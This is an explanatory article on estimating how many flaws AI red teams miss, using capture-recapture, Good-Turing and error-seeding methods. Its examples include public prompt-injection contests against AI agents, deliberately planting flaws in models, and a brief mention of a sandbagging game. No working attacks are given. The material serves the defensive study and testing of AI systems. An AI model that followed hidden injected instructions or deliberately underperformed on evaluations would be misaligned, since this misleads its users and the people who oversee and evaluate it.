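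Those failures can change how an organiser reads the overlap. A found 18 flaws that B did not, and without a log the formula treats B as having had a fair chance of finding all of them. Suppose the log shows that 9 of the 18 concern subjects B never tried, and that 4 of B's 12 unshared flaws concern subjects A never tried. In the subjects both teams tried, A found 21 flaws and B found 20, with 12 in common, which gives an estimated total of 35. The teams know 29 of those, so they have missed about 6. The other 13 known flaws are in subjects that only one team tried, where the overlap gives no information about how many remain.

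Entries need to be fine-grained enough to answer any question that someone may later ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which the card doesn't give. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

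### Discovery curves and the next new flaw

The organisers can use the times and flaw codes in the log to draw a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct flaws found so far against hours or attempts. A flattening curve suggests that the team is running out of flaws it can find.

The curves also allow a fair comparison between teams that worked for different lengths of time. A found 30 flaws in 100 hours and B found 24 in 60. The organisers can compare the two at hour 60 by reading A's total at that point from its curve. If A found flaws at a constant rate, that total would be 18, which is fewer than B's. This requires no assumption about how many flaws B would have found in another 40 hours.

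The log also gives an estimate of the chance that the next attempt will find something new. Suppose that 14 of A's 30 flaws appeared exactly once in its 2,000 attempts, 7 appeared twice and 9 more often. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of flaws seen once by the number of attempts:

14 / 2,000 = 0.7 per cent

This works because an attempt picked at random from the log has a 14 in 2,000 chance of having shown a flaw that no other attempt showed. If A carries on in the same way, it should need about 143 more attempts to find its next new flaw.

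*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs and checking how the program handles them. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. AFL's display showed the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours, so someone relying on it would have thought the search was becoming more productive.

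A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of flaws by taking the number found and adding the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. For A, that is 30 + 14²/(2 × 7) = 44. A and B have already found 42 flaws between them, so 44 seems too low for the whole model. Böhme recommends treating such totals as lower bounds when many items are hidden in places that a tester seldom reaches. As with overlap, the totals also leave out anything the tester could never have found, a limit that Böhme discusses in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018). An estimate from A's log therefore covers only flaws that testers who work like A would find.

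Both formulas depend on the number of repeat sightings, so the log must record which flaw each successful attempt showed, even if the team has already reported it. False verdicts also distort the estimates, because a judge's mistake will usually look like a flaw seen once. If 5 of the 14 flaws seen once were mistakes, the estimated chance of a new flaw would be 0.45 per cent instead of 0.7.

Many red teams also avoid repeats on purpose, writing up each flaw and then looking for another. If A never returned to any of its 30 flaws, all 30 would count as seen once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 1.5 per cent. The version of Chao1 for when nothing appears twice would give 30 + (30 × 29)/2 = 465 flaws. Böhme excludes fuzzers that are designed to do something new with every input, because his framework assumes that a tester can find the same thing twice. If a red team instead keeps hitting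 the easiest flaw, its logs will make it look as if little is left to find.

### Testers who learn as they go

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the chance of finding each flaw stays the same throughout. This holds for a fuzzer that generates inputs by a fixed recipe, but not for AFL, which keeps every input that reaches something new and builds further inputs from it. Each discovery therefore makes related discoveries more likely, which Böhme calls adaptive bias. Red-teamers learn in much the same way, since a tester who notices the model behaving oddly in one situation will try similar ones.

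The figures can be misleading in the meantime, as they were in his image-library run. Just before six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but AFL then suddenly found many more and had found 5,392 after a week. Early forecasts of how much of the code AFL would reach were also misleading. After ten minutes, the forecast for minute 15 was 71.7 per cent, but AFL reached 83.3 per cent. After ten hours, the forecast for hour 15 was correct to a tenth of a percentage point.

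The bias shrinks in a long run because AFL eventually has nothing new to build on and cycles through the same inputs. In Böhme's tests on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates became more accurate as the runs went on. A human team with 2,000 attempts may never reach that stage, and its best idea may come near the end of the exercise.

Later researchers have tried to correct for adaptive bias in fuzzers. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, gave the first probabilistic analysis of the bias and proposed two new classes of estimators. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, tried to predict how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code at a later time, so that its operator can stop when the rate falls below a threshold, such as ten new branches of the program in 15 minutes.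 In 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues wrote that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. They examined a recent hypothesis that the bias is smallest when the number of items seen once equals the number seen twice. Nobody seems to have tested any of these corrections on human red teams, which learn in less regular ways than AFL and leave far shorter records.

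Böhme also suggests a simpler check that would suit a red team, which is to make a prediction during the run and compare it with the result. Suppose A had seen 10 flaws exactly once after 1,500 attempts. The Good-Turing estimate is then 10/1,500, which predicts about three new flaws in the next 500 attempts. If A finds nine, it is probably learning, and the 0.7 per cent calculated at the end is likely to be too low as well. A's rate of 1.8 per cent over those last 500 attempts is a better guide to the next attempt. The organisers can also apply the Good-Turing estimate only to attempts that don't depend on earlier results, such as those in a random arm.

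### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan AI has run two competitions that invited the public to attack AI agents, which are models that use tools to do tasks such as handling email or editing code. Both produced unusually large records of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) describes a month-long contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a later one about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

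| | Published July 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the later contest, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The overall success rate therefore mostly reflects those 50 people. The organisers spread the effort across models by giving each model a random false name for each entrant, so that nobody could target a famous one. Most models drew between 130 and 160 entrants.

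Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, which Dziemian and colleagues take to mean that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to persistent attackers. This does not show that the models had an endless supply of flaws, because a single flaw that worked on 3 per cent of attempts would also make successes rise in a straight line. A discovery curve must count distinct flaws, but the paper plots successes, some of which clearly repeated one idea. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their wording, the largest group held 63 near-identical attacks, all from one entrant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That group could be counted as 21 flaws, one per scenario, or as one flaw if flaws are counted by technique.

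Judging was incomplete too. Entrants could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for a verdict. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and the success rate counts all the others as failures. Most probably were, but estimating missed flaws would require a verdict on every attempt, or at least on a random sample of the unsubmitted ones. The organisers also deleted exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario. This makes sense for a collection of attacks, but it removes some of the repeat sightings used in Good-Turing estimation. A red-team organiser can keep the repeats and mark them in the log.

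In the earlier contest, OpenAI's o3 was added late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because entrants had already practiced for weeks on the other models. An analyst who knew the time of each attempt could compare attempts on o3 only with attempts on other models in the same weeks. The prizes also influenced what people did. Some rewarded the total number of successes, which encourages people to repeat attacks that work, and others rewarded being first to break something, which encourages them to move on after a success.

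These records show which scenarios at least one entrant broke. In the later contest, entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The records can also be used to calculate success rates for these entrants, on these scenarios, under these rules. If successes were sorted into distinct flaws, they could provide a discovery curve for each busy entrant. The records can't be used to estimate missed flaws from overlap, because entrants chose their own targets and nothing prevented them from learning each other's methods. Several may have found the same attack because they knew the same published techniques.

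These logs contain working attacks, so organisers need to restrict access to them. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data to the UK and US government institutes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on any closed model.

### What a run of failures proves

Many red-team reports say that testers tried a certain number of prompts and none succeeded. Kaur calculates how much such a clean run should change anyone's mind. Take 520 independent prompts, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench, and ask whether a model produces harmful output on 0.1 per cent of prompts or on 0.05 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, a clean run has a 59 per cent chance. If it is 0.05 per cent, the chance is 77 per cent. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is

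(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean the test provided no evidence either way. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 44 per cent, down from 50. To reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten, the testers would need about 4,600 clean prompts.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, finding no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. Without assuming either rate, the same result puts an upper limit of 0.57 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Reporting this limit is more useful to the developer than reporting only that testers found nothing.

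These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent trial. Test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt, and if a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent prompts.

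For a human red team the reduction is much larger. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries a hundred things, choosing each one based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different person to start again with no shared information, as a second blinded team does. So if teams A and B both failed to produce some harmful behaviour in thousands of attempts, their organiser would have two trials.

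Two trials can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team would break an unacceptably risky model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails to break the model, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or 9. A passive test to distinguish the 0.1 per cent rate from the 0.05 per cent rate would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. But if the team would also break an acceptable model 85 per cent of the time, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

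Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and an organiser using the method needs real ones. The first can come from having the team test a model known to have the weakness, as with planted flaws. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

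### Comparing success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of success rates, such as ranking teams by successes per logged attempt, often mean little. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported an 89 per cent success rate for its own jailbreak method against 31 per cent for a rival on the same model. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and succeeded if the best response was harmful, while the rival had one try. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, without any jailbreak. With 50 tries at each request and the randomness of the model's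 responses set very high, they succeeded on 83 per cent of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge.

The judge can also create a difference in reported failure rates. In one calculation, two models each actually fail half the time, and the judge is right on 80 per cent of each model's outputs. It reports failure rates of 46 and 60 per cent because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

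The two competitions are another example, because their papers calculate success rates differently. The 2025 paper divides successes by user sessions and gives an average of 12.7 per cent, while the 2026 paper divides them by attempts and its figures work out at 3.2 per cent. This difference doesn't show that agents became four times harder to break. Successes divided by attempts come to about 3.4 per cent in the earlier contest, and successes divided by submissions come to 12.8 per cent in the later one. Even the 3.4 and 3.2 per cent rates aren't fully comparable, because the models and scenarios had changed and attackers in the later contest usually also had to hide what they had done from the user.

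With a full log, the organisers can calculate both teams' results in the same way. For example, they can count how many of the listed behaviours each team produced within its first 20 attempts at that behaviour, with one judge deciding for both teams. The limit on attempts matters because a rare behaviour is much more likely to appear in 100 attempts than in 20. If the log keeps only totals, the organisers cannot make this calculation. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because the logged data they had were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

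## Can independence be built in or checked instead of assumed?

A good attempt log can reveal some of the dependence between teams A and B, but the estimate of 60 flaws is still calculated as if they were independent. Epidemiologists avoid assuming independence by drawing one of their samples at random from a complete list of the people who might be ill. Software engineers avoid it by planting errors in a program and counting how many of them the testers find.

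### Drawing one sample at random

If a retirement community offers voluntary tests for an infection every Monday, residents who feel ill are more likely to come, so the positive results are a poor guide to how many people are infected. In *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recommend also testing a few residents picked at random from the list of residents after the voluntary session closes. They call this random sample the anchor stream. In a red-team exercise, the random arm would be the anchor stream, and the free-roaming teams would take the place of the volunteers.

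The random sample is independent of the volunteers because every resident has the same chance of being picked. If staff pick a tenth of the residents, they should catch about a tenth of the infected people who volunteered and about a tenth of those who stayed at home, however different the two groups are. In the covariance formula, the random arm has the same capture probability for every case, so its covariance with the teams' capture probabilities is zero, no matter how biased the teams are.

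### A list of 10,000 test cases

A red-team organiser first needs a list of test cases to draw from. Suppose the list combines 50 behaviours, 20 settings and 10 languages into 10,000 cases. One case might test whether the model reveals a customer's address while looking up an order in Portuguese. Teams test each case using a fixed protocol, for example ten standard conversations and one rule for what counts as a failure.

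Teams A and B search as they like and report their usual 42 flaws. The organiser notes which listed cases each flaw seems to affect, runs the protocol on them, and finds that 80 fail. The organiser then tests 1,000 cases drawn at random from the whole list. Twelve fail, and nine of those are among the 80.

The teams had therefore already found 75 per cent of the 12 failures in the sample. Since the sample is random, they have probably found about 75 per cent of all the failing cases on the list, which puts the total at 80/0.75, or about 107. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate with the random arm as the second team. The organiser could also ignore the teams' results and multiply the 12 failures by ten, which gives an estimate of 120.

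Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, compare these two approaches with a third that uses more of the data. Their estimator suits a first group that records only positive results, which is how red teams usually report. It takes the 80 known failures as they are and scales up only the three that the teams missed. The teams' 80 cases leave 9,920 others on the list, of which the organiser sampled 991, so the total is

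80 + 3 × 9,920 / 991 = 110

| Estimator | Calculation | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arm alone | 12 × 10 | 120 | 33 |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 80 × 12 / 9 | 107 | 17 |
| Combined | 80 + 3 × 9,920 / 991 | 110 | 16 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The estimates differ because the sample included nine of the teams' 80 failures, when eight would be expected. The estimate from the random arm alone multiplies those nine by ten, which gives 90 failures where the organiser knows of 80. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate uses 9 out of 80, or 11 per cent, as the share of the list that the sample covered, although the organiser knows that the share was 10 per cent. The combined estimator avoids both mistakes.

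Doerfler and colleagues simulated a list of 10,000 people, 500 of them ill, with a random sample of 1,000. All three approaches were right on average, with standard deviations of 52 for the combined estimator, 65 for the random sample alone and 89 for Chapman's version of Lincoln-Petersen. Voluntary testing found only about 38 per cent of the ill people, and the combined estimator gains more precision when that share is higher. In the red-team example, including the teams' 80 failures halves the standard error from the random arm alone. Without them, the organiser would need about 3,100 random tests instead of 1,000 to be as precise.

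The estimate is still rough. The random arm found three failing cases that the teams missed, which suggests they missed about 30 in all, but with so few cases the 95 per cent interval for that total runs from about 7 to 84.

#### Measuring dependence between the teams

The calculation treats A and B as one pooled team, so it holds whether or not their findings are independent. The random arm, like a third team, can also measure that dependence. Suppose that of the 12 sampled failures, both teams found four, A alone found three, B alone found two, and neither found three. These counts fill all four cells of the table, including the normally unknown number that both teams missed, and give an odds ratio of (4 × 3)/(3 × 2) = 2.

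Team C's list gave an odds ratio only for the flaws C found. A random sample represents the whole list of cases, so its odds ratio estimates the ratio for all the failing cases on that list. But twelve failures are too few for a good estimate, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 20.

### What the random arm requires

Lyles and colleagues set four conditions for the design, and all of them apply to red teams with small changes.

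- The teams must not know which cases are in the sample, because they might favour or avoid them. The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after both lists have closed.
- The organiser records passes as well as failures, with the identity of each case.
- Nearly every sampled case gets tested. People who refuse a medical test may differ from those who accept, and so may test cases with failed or blocked replies, which the organiser should rerun instead of dropping.
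- The test gives the right answer. Later versions of the method relax this condition.

#### When the teams' reports are wrong

In the example, the organiser ran the protocol on every case the teams seemed to have broken. Suppose the organiser had skipped this step, and the teams had claimed 130 failing cases, 14 of them in the random sample. Under the protocol, nine of those 14 fail and five pass. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 130 × 12 / 9, or about 173 failing cases.

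Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, use the random sample to estimate the share of reports that are true. Here that share is 9/14, or 64 per cent, so about 84 of the 130 reports are true. Adding the 30 that the teams missed gives a total of about 114.

The paper applies this correction to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospitals had reported 83 recurrences, and the researchers reviewed the medical records of 200 patients picked at random. The hospitals had reported recurrences in 17 of the 200, and the records confirmed 14. Chapman's formula gave an estimate of 178 recurrences, the corrected estimator gave 156, and the random sample alone gave 159.5. In simulations with 100 true cases, however, the corrected estimate was hardly more precise than the random sample alone when only a third of the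 first group's reports were true.

When Doerfler and colleagues returned to the same patients, they used only hospital reports that reviewers had validated. Their estimate was 161.5, with an interval of 130 to 203.5, compared with an interval of 113 to 206 for the random sample alone. A red-team organiser should usually do the same, because 130 extra runs of the protocol are few compared with the 1,000 in the sample.

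The protocol's judge can also make mistakes. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, allow for errors in both groups. They start from an older correction for an imperfect test,

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where Se is the share of real failures that the test detects and Sp is the share of passes that it correctly calls passes. The makers of a medical test publish these figures. For a language-model judge, the organiser has to measure them against human labels.

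The correction works badly when failures are rare. The automatic judge FAR.AI tested wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. At that rate, 1,000 harmless outputs would produce about 23 false alarms, nearly twice the 12 failures in the example, and the formula would put the true rate at zero. People should therefore read every output the judge flags, which is a few dozen at most, and a random sample of those it passes, to estimate how many real failures it misses.

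### What the random arm leaves out

The estimate of 110 covers only the cases on the list. A failure in an eleventh language, or of a kind nobody thought to list, is counted in neither the 80 nor the 30. The list therefore plays the same role as the written scope of the exercise, and the organiser should finish it before seeing any results.

The estimate also leaves out failures that the protocol cannot trigger. If A's best discovery needs a long conversation and the protocol uses short ones, the case passes and the flaw is not counted, although A found it. A more thorough protocol would include such flaws but take longer. If a person spent half an hour on each sampled case, the random arm would take 500 hours, five times as long as team A worked. An organiser with a cheap automatic protocol can run it on all 10,000 cases and count the failures without sampling. The random arm is worth having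 when the protocol is good enough to give interesting results but too slow or expensive to run on every case.

The two estimates also use different units, since A and B's overlap gave 60 flaws and the random arm gives 110 failing cases. The 30 cases that the teams missed could be 30 separate flaws or one flaw that appears in 30 settings. A flaw that affects many cases is more likely to turn up in the sample, so the flaws that remain hidden will tend to affect few cases.

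The method helps address the complaint that overlap estimates count trivial and serious problems alike. Lyles and colleagues extend it from counts to averages, such as the average level of a substance in patients' blood. Suppose adjudicators score severity from 0 to 10. If the 80 known failures average 6 and the three that the teams missed average 2, the estimated average for all 110 failures is (80 × 6 + 30 × 2)/110, or 4.9. This suggests that the teams missed mostly mild failures. Three scores are weak evidence of that, but overlap alone gives no evidence about the severity of missed failures.

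#### Rare failures

A random sample provides little information when failures are rare. If the list held only ten failing cases, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 35 per cent of the time. Even if the teams already knew about every failure in the sample, they could still have missed as many as 28 other failures in the list, at 95 per cent confidence.

Chapman's formula also becomes unreliable here. In Doerfler and colleagues' simulations with a list of 1,000, a sample of 100 and 50 true cases, its estimates averaged 46. With a list of 250, a sample of 25 and 13 true cases, they averaged 8. The combined estimator was still right on average in the smaller case, but its standard deviation was 8.6, so the estimate from a single exercise could be far off.

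Lyles and colleagues give a formula for planning the size of the sample. If the organiser expects the teams to miss *m* failing cases and wants a standard error of *s*, the share of the list to test is approximately

m / (m + s²)

If 30 cases were missed, estimating that number with a standard error of 10 requires testing 23 per cent of the list, or 2,300 cases. A standard error of 5 requires testing 55 per cent. The organiser can use the tests more efficiently by dividing the list into groups and sampling some more heavily, for instance testing half of the cases that could cause serious injury and a twentieth of the rest. Doerfler and colleagues note that the estimates for the groups can be added to get the total.

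### Planting flaws

The other approach, which software engineers call error seeding, doesn't need a list. They usually credit it to Harlan Mills, who proposed it at IBM in the early 1970s. Someone adds known errors to a program, and testers look for errors without knowing which were planted. If they find half of the planted errors, they have probably found about half of the natural ones.

Suppose the organiser plants 32 flaws in the model before A and B start. Besides their usual natural flaws, the teams find these.

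| Planted flaws | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A missed it | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Because the organiser knows how many flaws were planted, they can count the 18 that neither team found. This fills the bottom-right cell of the inner table, which is always empty for natural flaws. A's capture probability is 10/32, or 31 per cent, and B's is 8/32, or 25 per cent. The odds ratio is (4 × 18)/(6 × 4) = 3, so the teams are not independent.

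Together the teams found 14 of the 32, or 44 per cent. If they also found 44 per cent of the natural flaws, the 42 they found come from a total of 42/0.4375 = 96, and they missed 54. An odds ratio of 3 gives the same total, as does each team's own capture probability, since 30/0.3125 and 24/0.25 are both 96. Real counts would not agree so exactly. The 95 per cent interval for the teams' joint success rate runs from about 28 to 61 per cent, which puts the total between 69 and 149.

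Planted flaws also provide the detection rate that Kaur's method needs. Of the 32 planted flaws, 18 were missed by both teams. Two failed searches for a particular kind of flaw are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist, lowering the odds by a factor of only 32/18, or about 1.8.

#### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planting flaws replaces the assumption that the teams are independent with the assumption that planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones. If the planted flaws are easier to find, so that the teams find 70 per cent of them but still 44 per cent of the natural ones, the estimate drops from 96 to 60. If the planted flaws are harder to find, the estimate rises.

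Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so estimates based on them could err in either direction. The person who plants a flaw has to think of it first, and testers may think of the same things, which would make it easier to find. But a natural flaw often appears in related forms, such as the same weakness in several languages, whereas a planted one may exist in a single narrow situation and be harder to find. AuditBench showed that the way a developer trains a behaviour into a model changes how easily an auditor finds it, so the choice of technique matters too.

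*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares real and artificial flaws directly, though the task was to repair security bugs in code, not to find them. It tested 14 language models on 15 real bugs and 41 artificial ones. The models that overlapped most shared six or seven repairs of real bugs with other models (40 to 47 per cent of the real bugs). On the artificial bugs, most models shared between one and four repairs (2 to 10 per cent).

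This difference is better evidence that artificial flaws can be harder than that testers agree less about them. The models repaired fewer of the artificial bugs, which left less room for overlap, and all but one of the artificial bugs that any model repaired were also repaired by at least one other. If the difference did measure dependence, it would mean that artificial flaws make testers look more independent than they are.

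An organiser can partly check whether planted flaws resemble natural ones by comparing how often both teams find them. Of the 42 natural flaws that A and B found between them, 12 (29 per cent) were on both lists. Of the 14 planted flaws they found, 4 (also 29 per cent) were on both lists. If the planted figure had been 60 per cent, the planted flaws would probably have been too easy. A match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the planted flaws could be easier to find, which raises overlap, while the teams' results on them are less dependent, which lowers it.

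Flaws that the developer has already found and repaired are a more realistic source of planted flaws, because they arose naturally and the organiser can restore them by undoing the repairs in the test copy. But because somebody has already found them, they are probably easier to find as a group than the flaws nobody has found yet, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

#### What planting does to the tested model

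An organiser can plant a flaw by training the model further, adding an instruction to its system prompt, or opening a gap in a filter. Further training comes closest to how many natural flaws arise, but it may also remove natural flaws or create new ones, and the teams are then no longer testing the model that the developer means to release. An instruction in the system prompt does not change the model, but a team that gets the model to reveal the prompt will see every flaw planted there. A gap in a filter avoids both problems, but it can only stand in for natural gaps in filters.

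However the flaws are planted, the organiser should rerun every natural finding on the original model and leave out any that do not appear there. This catches flaws that the planting created but not those it removed, because no team could have found them. The developer also has to keep the altered copy away from users and destroy it afterwards.

Planting also gives the teams more to find, which can lower the share they find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file, 55 per cent when there were three, 44 per cent with five and 39 per cent with nine. The paper attributes this to a tendency to stop after finding a few. Human teams with fixed hours may do the same.

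If the planted and natural flaws are in the same model, crowding should affect both alike, so the ratio between them should stay the same. Measuring the capture probability on a separate practice model with few flaws can make the estimated total too low. For example, Qwen finds 3.5 vulnerabilities on average in a file with nine. Dividing that by 0.91, its success rate on files with one vulnerability, would give an estimated total of fewer than four. An organiser who uses a practice model should therefore give it about as many flaws as the real one seems to have.

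Several published exercises use parts of these designs. Li and colleagues draw their tests at random, but they have no teams that searched freely, whose coverage the sample could measure. AuditBench and the sandbagging game planted behaviours in models, but neither used the results to estimate how many natural flaws remained.

Planted flaws can also show how much the random arm's protocol misses. If the organiser plants flaws that should make 20 listed cases fail, and the protocol catches 15 of them, its estimated detection rate is about 75%. The three failures that it found and the teams had missed then represent about four, and the estimated number of listed failures that the teams missed rises from 30 to 40.

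## How many teams, and how much work from each?

Even if planted flaws or a random arm showed that teams A and B were independent, the estimate of 60 flaws would still depend on an overlap of 12, and two equally good teams might by chance have shared 9 flaws or 15. An organiser can work out the likely error from chance in advance and use it to decide how many teams to hire and for how long.

### The error due to chance

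Take two independent teams with capture probabilities p₁ and p₂, and N flaws that are all equally easy to find. The typical error of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, as a share of the true total, is approximately

√[ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (N p₁ p₂) ]

This follows from a result in Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, which concerns two inspectors checking M manufactured items with λ defects each on average. They show that the variance of the estimated λ (the square of its typical error) is about

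λ [1 + (1/p₁ − 1)(1/p₂ − 1)] / M

The 1 at the start of the bracket allows for the number of defects varying from batch to batch. A frozen model has a fixed number of flaws, so the 1 drops out. Writing N for λM, dividing by λ² and taking the square root gives the first formula.

For a model with 100 flaws, it produces these figures.

| Capture probability of both teams | Flaws each team finds | Expected overlap | Typical error | Chance of no overlap |
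|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 23% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 10% | practically none |

N p₁ p₂ is the expected number of flaws that both teams find, and the precision of the estimate depends mainly on this number. The 90 per cent in the top row is a rough guide, because the approximation is unreliable when the overlap is very small. If each team found ten flaws, one shared flaw would give an estimate of 100 flaws in total, two would give 50 and three would give 33.

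For the running example, with capture probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the error is √(0.5 × 0.6 / 12), or 16 per cent, which is 9 or 10 flaws on a total of 60. All of this uncertainty is about the 18 missed flaws, because the teams have already found the other 42. The uncertainty is greater on the high side. At 95 per cent confidence, an overlap of 12 is compatible with any total from 47 to 94, so the teams may have missed as few as 5 flaws or as many as 52.

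The relative error grows as a model improves. Two teams with capture probabilities of 0.5 have a typical error of 10 per cent on 100 flaws, 20 per cent on 25 and 32 per cent on 10. The absolute error, which may matter more to the developer, shrinks from 10 flaws to 5 to about 3.

### When the teams share nothing

Zero overlap sets a lower limit on the number of flaws but no upper limit. If A had found 30 flaws and B 24 with none in common, the total would be at least 268 at 95 per cent confidence. With fewer flaws than that, two independent teams would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by three gives a quick approximation of the lower limit, here 240. A total of 1,000 or 10,000 would make zero overlap even more likely, so the 774 from Chapman's formula is one point in an open-ended range.

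Short lists give a much weaker limit. Two teams that found five flaws each, with none in common, could conclude only that there are at least 14, including the 10 they found. This limit also assumes independence, so it does not apply to teams that searched different subjects.

Chapman's formula can also give a reassuringly low estimate when the teams have found almost nothing. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors looking for 30 defects. In their least favourable case, one inspector had a 9 per cent chance of finding any given defect and the other had a 1 per cent chance. The plain formula gave no estimate in 977 of 1,000 runs. Chapman's version always gave one, but the median was 90 per cent too low. For example, if one inspector finds three defects and the other finds none, it estimates a total of 3.

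If the teams' findings don't overlap, the organiser should report the lower limit and both teams' hours, and say that the exercise was too small to estimate a total. If the teams are still blinded, they can also keep working.

### What software inspections found

The main evidence on how many teams to use comes from software inspections and is roughly 20 or more years old. Briand and colleagues reanalysed two experiments run at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals worked alone to find defects in requirements documents for a cash machine, a car park and satellite ground software. The eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers.

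The researchers formed every possible group of inspectors for each document, which gave 139 pairs, 211 groups of three and 195 groups of four. They then compared each group's estimate with the known number of defects.

| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all defects and all inspectors as alike | 36% low | 28% low |
| Allows for inspectors of different ability (Lincoln-Petersen, for a pair) | 45% low | 34% low |
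| Allows for defects of different difficulty (the jackknife) | 52% low | 28% low |

With four or more inspectors, the median error of the estimators that allow some defects to be easier to find than others was between 5 and 16 per cent. Briand and colleagues therefore advised against using these methods with fewer than four inspectors unless the methods had been shown to work in that setting. An earlier version of the study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), also found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four, and that underestimation could be substantial. It notes that biologists recommend at least five rounds of trapping, and preferably seven or ten, but offer no quantitative evidence for those numbers.

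In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of distinct flaws found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one team found, where *k* is the number of teams. For A and B this gives 42 + 30/2 = 57. It did badly with pairs because, with two teams, the estimate can never be more than one and a half times the number found. When they have found only a third of the flaws, the estimate is therefore at most half the true number.

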